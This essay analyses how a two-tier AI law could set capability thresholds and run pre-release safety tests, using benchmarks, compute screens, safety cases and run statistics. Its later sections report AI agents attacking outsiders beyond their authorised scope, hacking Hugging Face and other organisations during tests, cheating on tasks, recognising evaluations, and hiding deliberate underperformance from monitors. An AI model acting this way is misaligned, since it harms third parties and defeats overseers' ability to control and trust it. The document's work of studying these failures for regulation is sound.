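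Other lawmakers avoid defining superhuman AI. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This standard would let the Secretary act on a danger that nobody had foreseen when Congress wrote the law, but developers could not tell in advance which models it would cover. For routine testing before release, companies would need a more predictable standard.

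### The thresholds that developers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have written thresholds for dangerous abilities, mostly set separately for each field. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at the Critical level if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

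In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The framework calls for adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help well-resourced experts to make new ones that could do far more damage. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model would cross the higher threshold for AI research if it led to two years of progress in one year, measured by the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated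 that effective compute, which combines hardware growth with efficiency gains, had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or more than a thousandfold.

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels in fields that include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. Google also sets a lower alert threshold so that it has time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. A law could include a similar margin so that regulators have time to act before a dangerous ability is fully developed.

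In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, although it wrote in the system card that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By October, Anthropic had not announced that any model had crossed its AI research threshold.

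In each of these cases, the company that built the model wrote the threshold and made the final judgement. Outside testers examined some of the models but did not assign the levels. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) accept that letting developers classify their own systems is fast, but note that nobody independent verifies the result. They consider statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse, and would prefer an independent evaluation body to certify each classification.

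A legislature could adopt much of the companies' wording, which is more precise than "superhuman". But it would have to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Astra in August. An inconclusive test would keep a model out of the strict tier if the regulator has to prove that the model is over the line, but would put it in if the developer has to prove that it is under. Toh and Jain would put a system provisionally in the next tier up until its developer supplies the missing evidence. That makes sense for the few models that could do extreme harm, and it gives their developers a reason to pay for better tests. But applying the same rule to every small model would impose the burden that the two-tier policy is supposed to avoid.

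### Could a benchmark score be the line?

A score looks easier to enforce than a judgement about "significant" help. Three well-known measures of general ability show what can go wrong.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

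Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β determines how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A law might require tests for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week.

In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. The model would be under a 40-hour line on the lowest figure and over it on the other two. Anthropic has estimated that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 71 hours would take about 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 18 months.

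If a law counts cheating as failure, a model that cheats more has a shorter time horizon and is more likely to escape the strict tier, even though a habit of cheating is a reason for more scrutiny. If the law counts cheating as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. METR also regards measurements of horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet reliably determine whether a model crosses a 40-hour line.

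The horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80 per cent, it is h / 4^(1/β), a quarter of the usual 50 per cent figure if β is 1. A model with a 71-hour horizon at 50 per cent would then have a horizon of only about 18 hours at 80 per cent and fall below the line again. An 80 per cent standard may be better for routine office work, but even 50 per cent may be too high for a criminal who can run an attack many times and needs it to work once.

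ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra two scores on the day the model came out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with another harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available. If the legal line were 90 per cent, whether Astra was in the strict tier would depend on which harness was used.

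The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models. A safety rule should use the higher one, because customers and criminals can also put better software around a model. A model under the line at its release could then cross it months later because somebody had written better software for it. By then it would be too late to restrict an open-weight model.

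Benchmarks can also become useless for setting a threshold within months. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness. A legislator in March could have thought a 50 per cent threshold was safely distant, but a model crossed it before most legislatures could have passed the bill. Once several models score close to 100 per cent, the test can no longer show which is more capable. Even a perfect score would not mean that a model is dangerous, and the foundation behind the benchmark says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

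The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, so that a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can add harder benchmarks to the index as the old ones saturate. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and Astra scored 167. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year.

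The index is also steadier than METR's horizon. Two editions gave OpenAI's o1 scores of 142.3 and 142.7, a difference equal to about ten days of progress at the current rate. However, a company's legal duties would depend on a private organisation's choice of benchmarks. If the law froze one edition to prevent that, models would eventually reach the top scores on its benchmarks. The index also measures general ability, so a model with an ordinary total could still be unusually good at designing viruses. The index could therefore help to decide which models to examine closely, but it could not establish which ones are dangerous.

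Developers now have a commercial reason to get the highest scores they can, and Altman has complained about the resulting gaming. If a high score brought a delay and a government test, developers would have a reason to report low scores. A law therefore could not rely on marketing figures or on the developer's choice of harness.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

A capability threshold can be fixed or can move with the best current model. Brundage and colleagues choose a moving threshold for their proposed audits, defining frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best score on Epoch's index was 167 in September 2026 and is rising by 14 points a year, so this threshold would be about 153. GPT-5, which was the state of the art in August 2025, is already below it.

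Suppose Congress instead fixed the line at 160. At the same rate of progress, the leading developer would have crossed it about six months before Astra, and developers a year behind would cross it around March 2027. After that, more companies would enter the strict tier every year, and none would leave unless Congress raised the line.

A line that moves up as the best models improve would keep the strict tier small, but it could now let a small company release a model as capable as GPT-5 without a test. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, as a precaution, when it released the model. Releasing an equally capable model untested would be safe only if defences had improved since then.

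Setting a moving line also requires knowing which model is the most capable. If that model is still in internal deployment, outsiders will set the line too low. And if the leading companies slow down, as Altman has promised, other companies will catch up and enter the strict tier even though no model has become more dangerous than the leaders' already were.

A law could use both a moving line and fixed ones. A moving line is a sensible way to determine who has to run capability tests, because unforeseen dangers are most likely to appear first in the most capable models. A fixed line for each dangerous ability should then determine which models enter the strict tier.

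### Screening by compute, deciding by capability

In a two-stage design, training compute determines which models need a capability test, and the test result determines which of those models enter the strict tier. Capability tests take expert work, and most models plainly don't need them.

The capability test would decide which tier a model enters, not whether its developer may release it. A model would enter the strict tier if it *could* help to make a weapon. Its developer would then have to show that safeguards prevent this, or that only trusted users will get access. OpenAI followed the same sequence with Astra, although it made both decisions itself.

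Toh and Jain use several measures in a similar way. Their three tiers determine who may have access to a model, but the method could also decide which models need safety tests. Compute can put a model in a higher tier but cannot keep it out of one. Benchmarks give a better estimate of its capability, and tests for dangerous capabilities carry the most weight at the boundary of the top tier. They also rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. Finally, they consider the field in which people use the system and its declared purpose. The highest rating decides:

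tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose)

Under this rule, a developer cannot offset a dangerous ability by pointing to low scores elsewhere or calling the product educational. But Toh and Jain would also put every system offered for operational use in aviation, finance or critical infrastructure in the top tier. That could include an airline's program for predicting when a part will wear out. A two-tier policy would need a narrower rule, under which a system's field matters only if the system itself could cause extreme harm.

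Tests in the second stage should measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, especially if its developer plans to publish the weights. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute. Testers who treated that model's refusals as a lack of ability would have been measuring a safeguard that many people could afford to remove.

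Errors in the two stages compound. If the screen flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and the tests identify 90 per cent of those flagged, the system finds only 81 per cent. Most proposals nonetheless begin with a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, for example, would cover developers that start a training run above 10^26 FLOP, including those that publish open-source systems, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

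Three models show how much the choice of definition matters. Astra is a current flagship. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was among the strongest open-weight models in September 2026, when Xiaomi reported that it scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 53 for Astra. Evo 2 is a biology model from the Arc Institute, trained on DNA sequences. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters.

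| Model | Exceeds people in most domains (the Act's September wording) | General-purpose and no more than a year behind the best | At least 10^25 FLOP, then High or CB-1 in one dangerous field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Disputed | Yes | Yes, because of its cyber abilities |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Probably not | Probably | Only if it passes the compute screen and then reaches the level |
| Evo 2, smaller version | No | No | No, because the screen excludes it before any test |

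Astra's entry in the last column assumes that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This is very likely, because it is a flagship model released three years after GPT-4 passed that figure. MiMo is harder to place. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, so a leading one would be well within a year of the frontier. But a model that uses only 40 billion parameters for each token would have to train on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. If MiMo uses that few, it could be close to the frontier and still have too little training compute for the test to cover it.

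Evo 2 falls outside all three definitions. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 trillion DNA letters, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12), or 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the screen in the table. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Another developer might not, and none of the three definitions would require anyone to check.

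Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The smaller version of Evo 2 used almost exactly that much training compute, and the larger version used well over it, at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A two-tier law could restore this threshold as a second screen, followed by a short biological test for the models it catches. Some university laboratories would then have to put their models through a test meant for the most dangerous ones, though most should pass quickly.

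## What a safety test before release can and cannot show

The developer of a model in the strict tier has to show that it is safe enough to release. This takes seven steps, and testers agree on how to do only some of them.

| Step | What testers do | How far they agree on method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the harms | Name the disasters that the model might help to cause | Leading developers cover similar fields but have no common list |
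| 2. Draw out the model's best performance | Give it tools, time and repeated attempts | No agreed budget |
| 3. Measure dangerous capabilities | Set the model tasks, or let people use it and see what they achieve | Good rules for trials with people, many competing sets of tasks |
| 4. Measure behaviour | Watch for harmful actions that nobody requested | No standard scenarios or scoring |
| 5. Test the safeguards | Try to get harmful help past refusals and filters | Mostly the developer's own attacks and scoring |
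| 6. Write a safety case | Argue from the evidence that the release is safe enough | A familiar form in other industries, no agreed content for AI |
| 7. Compare with a pass mark | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Companies set their own, and the US government's cyber threshold is secret |

Brundage and colleagues call the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent". Governments are not much further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, rated 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. A law that only told developers to "test for safety" would let whoever ran the test decide most of what that meant.

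### From a harm to a measurable task

Testers start from a particular harm and turn it into a question a test can answer, because nobody can test a model for safety in general. For example, "Could one person with this model take over a small company's network within a week?" is specific about the attacker, the goal and the time limit, while "Could criminals misuse this model?" is too vague to test. A good question also includes a comparison, because a model adds little danger if the same person could do as well with a search engine. If testers leave out a harm at this stage, later steps can't make up for it, because nobody will run a test for that harm.

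Testers then have to get the best performance they can out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. They give it suitable software, let it work for a long time, and switch off refusals that would hide what it can do. Even a careful team has to limit this effort. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits each of its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this cap understates what the newest models can do. On longer exercises the institute allows 100 million tokens, and scores are still rising when the models reach that limit. A regulator deciding on a release needs the scores from the higher limit.

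### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known capability test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts.

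Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 out of 10 with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two counts alone don't prove that the newer version was better. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and that is evidence that it was better. A model's reported count can also change. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in two of ten attempts, and UK AISI later reported three.

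A regulator doesn't need a precise success rate to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, though, because one success shows that the model can do the task. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The main weakness of the exercise is that the simulated network has no defenders and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas in a real company a failed first attempt might alert somebody. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

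That is enough to send a model for closer examination, but not to show whether it meets OpenAI's definition of High capability, which refers to reasonably well-defended targets. Tests on real software come closer to answering that question. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular set Astra challenges on real systems without planting any flaws for it to find. Astra found and exploited several previously unreported flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

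A model may score highly on a test because it saw the answers in training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about this problem, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that were still unknown. A legally required test would also need new questions regularly.

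### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model that answers questions well may still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work. The best way to test whether it helps is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. Testers can borrow agreed standards for such trials from medicine. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) registered their main measure in advance, kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, and followed the usual guidelines for reporting trials.

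In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Seventy-six people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

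These results are some evidence against a very large effect, but they don't rule out a substantial one. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 90 per cent would take about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

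Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells, at 69 per cent against 55 per cent, and more of its members reached nearly every intermediate stage. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

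A regulator could use the trial to correct predictions based on question-and-answer tests. The models available to novices in the AI group included o3, which had beaten expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet novices with AI completed the three core tasks no more often than those without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. But the trial can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Repeating the trial for each new model would take eight weeks of laboratory work, but the voluntary American arrangement gives the government at most 30 days.

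### Attacks that nobody requested

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. A model that works for hours on its own may also do harm that nobody asked for, and testers have to look for that separately. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI did so. The researchers gave OpenAI's models a difficult hacking exercise and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. The list did not include the public internet, but the internet seemed reachable. In the main tests, the model's notes on its earlier work recorded repeated failures. Another AI model simulated all the systems and people, so no attack could do real damage.

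The team measured how often each model tried to attack outsiders by planting malicious code in open-source software, a form of supply-chain attack. Astra tried to deliver the code in 29 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios, in none. Some runs ended before the model got past an earlier obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the researchers had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and they think these would probably have stopped much of it.

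Astra tried to deliver malicious code far less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra requested permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The automated reply was always to go on and use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs.

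A regulator could reasonably conclude from these results that Astra's own restraint is not enough and that its developer must show the filters and other controls work. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out attacks on strangers, so the 29 per cent rate does not show how often customers' hacking exercises will end in one.

The choice of scenarios can even reverse the ranking of two models. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0 per cent. In UK AISI's test, however, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol, its predecessor. Both results may be correct, because a model can learn to behave well in situations like those in its training and still behave badly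 in others. A regulator with only one of the two reports would have got the comparison wrong for the other test's conditions, and neither test reproduces customers' ordinary use of the model.

### Testing the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on refusals, filters and limits on who can use it. Testers try to get harmful help from the model despite these safeguards. A developer that trains a model to resist certain attacks and then tests it with the same attacks learns very little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in one set of tests came from an automated attacker that the company had not used in training.

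The company also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, the chance that the model resists them all falls to one half at about 330 attempts. For some of its other tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. That is a better measure for a regulator, because someone planning a serious crime will not give up after one refusal. None of these results is much help in judging an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

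### The safety case and the pass mark

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write them. With a safety case, the developer must explain why its product is safe, instead of completing a list of tests that officials wrote before they knew the product.

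For a hosted model with strong hacking skills, the main claim might be that releasing it publicly will not give criminals significant help with major attacks. Several smaller claims would support it: the model refuses most dangerous requests, filters catch most of the rest, staff notice and suspend abusers quickly, and nobody can steal the model. Each claim needs its own evidence and a list of assumptions, such as which tools customers will have. A reviewer can then challenge one claim without disputing the whole document.

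How the claims in a safety case depend on each other needs as much checking as the claims themselves. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 dangerous request in 100, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. If both always fail on the same requests, for example because of the same unusual wording, 1 in 100 gets past both. A safety case that multiplies the two rates without evidence that the failures are unrelated could understate the risk by a factor of 100.

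The reviewer then compares the result with a pass mark, which should be set before the test begins. The World Internet Conference also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance. In practice, the decision also depends on judgement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases its August finding about Astra on both test results and expert assessments, and gives no score that would have been decisive. The US government's threshold for its own cyber tests is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets that threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It makes sense to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but developers could be told how much risk is acceptable without seeing them.

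A usable pass mark for behaviour would specify a harm, a maximum rate, a level of confidence and the conditions of use. For example, a law might require 95 per cent confidence that an agent attacks outsiders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing the harm in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, testers can reject with 95 per cent confidence any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't reject is:

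(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Runs without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so they need about 47,000 runs in total to make the same claim. A reported failure rate of 0 per cent means little unless the developer also says how many runs it did.

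Thirty thousand short, automated runs are feasible, at 1,000 a day for 30 days. Long runs are harder because 30,000 of them, at 100 million tokens each, would use 3 trillion tokens and cost $15 million at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. If customers give a model a million tasks a day, that rate allows 100 failures a day, which is tolerable if the failure is a rude message but not if it is an attack on a hospital.

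The calculation also assumes independent runs, and real tests rarely have them. UK AISI's researchers started with 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. A model that behaves well in one run of a scenario will probably do so in the next, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

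Here m is the number of runs of each scenario, and ρ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 500 runs, m = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number of runs is 500 / 3, or about 167. If no run failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.8 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. If testers ran the same 100 scenarios 300 times each, they would have 30,000 runs but an effective number of only about 200, and a bound of 1.5 per cent. They would need many more different scenarios to get a bound near 1 in 10,000.

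Nor are the scenarios a representative sample of what customers will do. The failure rate in use is an average over all kinds of situation:

rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is a situation's share of all use, and each p is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose that testers cover 99 per cent of use and that the model never fails there, but that it fails a tenth of the time in the remaining 1 per cent. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the legal limit in the example. Extra runs in the situations already covered would not reveal these failures. UK AISI's scenarios are biased in a different way, because the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble. This helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how common failures are. In September OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not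 establish reliability across settings.

The formula fits deliberate misuse even less well, because criminals don't choose requests at random. They look for one that works, then reuse and share it. An average failure rate is most useful for accidents and unrequested actions.

### When a good result misleads

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this changes the model's behaviour, the test no longer shows how it will behave for customers. Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra samples at high reasoning effort. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or it might do something harmful because it has concluded that the victims are not real.

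Souly and colleagues met the second problem when Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real and sometimes gave their artificiality as a reason for attacking. The researchers think this may have contributed to the 29 per cent, but they still consider the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and it broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. Some of its evidence was also wrong. In one run, it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted 63 characters. Its written reasons may therefore have been excuses for the attack rather than its cause. Researchers also could not tell how far models under test at UK AISI believed they were in a fictional exercise when they tried to hack real third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during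 testing* (2026).

Testers rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, but this text is becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately and avoid detection, the monitors could miss it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and nobody has shown that it underperforms without being told to. But if a model can hide its ability when asked, a low score with innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

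Even without any deception, poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. This happens when testers use clumsy software or stop too early. Tools that people add after release can also make a test result out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* pointed this out, along with the risk that models would recognise tests. It concluded that testing before deployment was necessary but not sufficient, and that governments should also forbid the development of some systems. A supporter of the two-tier policy can accept the criticism without supporting such a ban, provided the safety case lists the tools and uses it covers.

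### How testers can rely less on any one result

Testers can combine methods with different weaknesses. Question-and-answer tests are cheap and cover a lot of ground, but their results overestimated how much novices would gain in the laboratory. Trials with people are realistic but slow and small. Simulated scenarios can include dangerous situations but may look artificial. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks are much closer to ordinary work than UK AISI's scenarios, though they contain fewer temptations. If such different methods all indicated that a model was safe, that would be much stronger evidence than the same number of runs of one test. When their results conflict, as they did for Astra, the developer should have to explain why before release.

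Evaluators can also do more with better access. Souly and colleagues learned how often Astra questioned whether its surroundings were real only because they could read its full chain of thought. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine the inside of the model, the training process and company records, and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies mostly on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, auditors can't meet a legal requirement to prove that a developer has concealed nothing.

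A margin of safety allows for error in the measurement. Suppose officials decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20-hour hacking tasks. If they think testers might miss half of its true ability, and that better tools could double that ability after release, they should set the test limit at 20 / (2 × 2), or five hours. These factors are guesses, but a 20-hour limit also relies on a guess, that both factors are one. With a margin, more harmless models will need a full safety case, which is easier to justify for a tier with a handful of models than for every developer. Open-weight models need a larger margin than hosted ones.

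Monitoring after release can supply more evidence than any test can. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not appear in 1,000 test runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a million real tasks. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools for signs of misbehaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop being true, so a major update to a model would require new tests. Updates can add capabilities. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a network that the earlier one could not.

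But monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun, so it suits harms that a company can stop or reverse. Where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference wants dangerous-capability tests before deployment, along with ways to restrict a system, return to an earlier version or shut it down. A developer that hosts its model can promise these controls in its safety case, but one that releases the weights can't, so its whole case has to rest on evidence from before the release.

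## Whether a check at release comes too late

Pre-deployment testing is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when customers or the public get access to it. This is true for many harms, since a criminal can't ask a chatbot for help until he has access to it. Release is also a convenient time for a regulator to check a model because it happens in public on a known date, whereas only the company knows which models its staff are running.

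But a model can act for weeks or months before that date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) mentions three dangers from this period: someone inside the company could misuse the model, someone could steal it, or the model could do something harmful by itself. A test at release comes too late for all three. In 2026, developers and a government tester reported many cases of the third danger.

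### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of supposedly isolated agents when they broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the model that escaped as unreleased, so a release gate, a rule that a model must pass a safety test before release, would not have applied. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI was running the kind of evaluation that a release gate would require.

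Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Models from Meta and Google have also breached outside companies during tests. A check at release would have governed whether these developers could offer the models to customers, but it would not have covered how they set up their tests. A model that a company keeps for itself might never undergo the check.

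UK AISI had the same problem. It gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and it recorded 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that some agents took sustained action against real people. A release gate would not have prevented this either. It would require testers like UK AISI to run more of these evaluations, which could make such incidents more frequent unless the testers also improve their security.

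An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Whether a check at release would have come too late depends on who was running the agent. A release gate would not cover an agent that OpenAI was training or using internally. If a customer had been running it, the model should already have passed the gate, and the incident would mean the test had missed something.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. California is suing the company, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's notices and the lawsuit may count different things, and no court has tested the state's claim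 yet.

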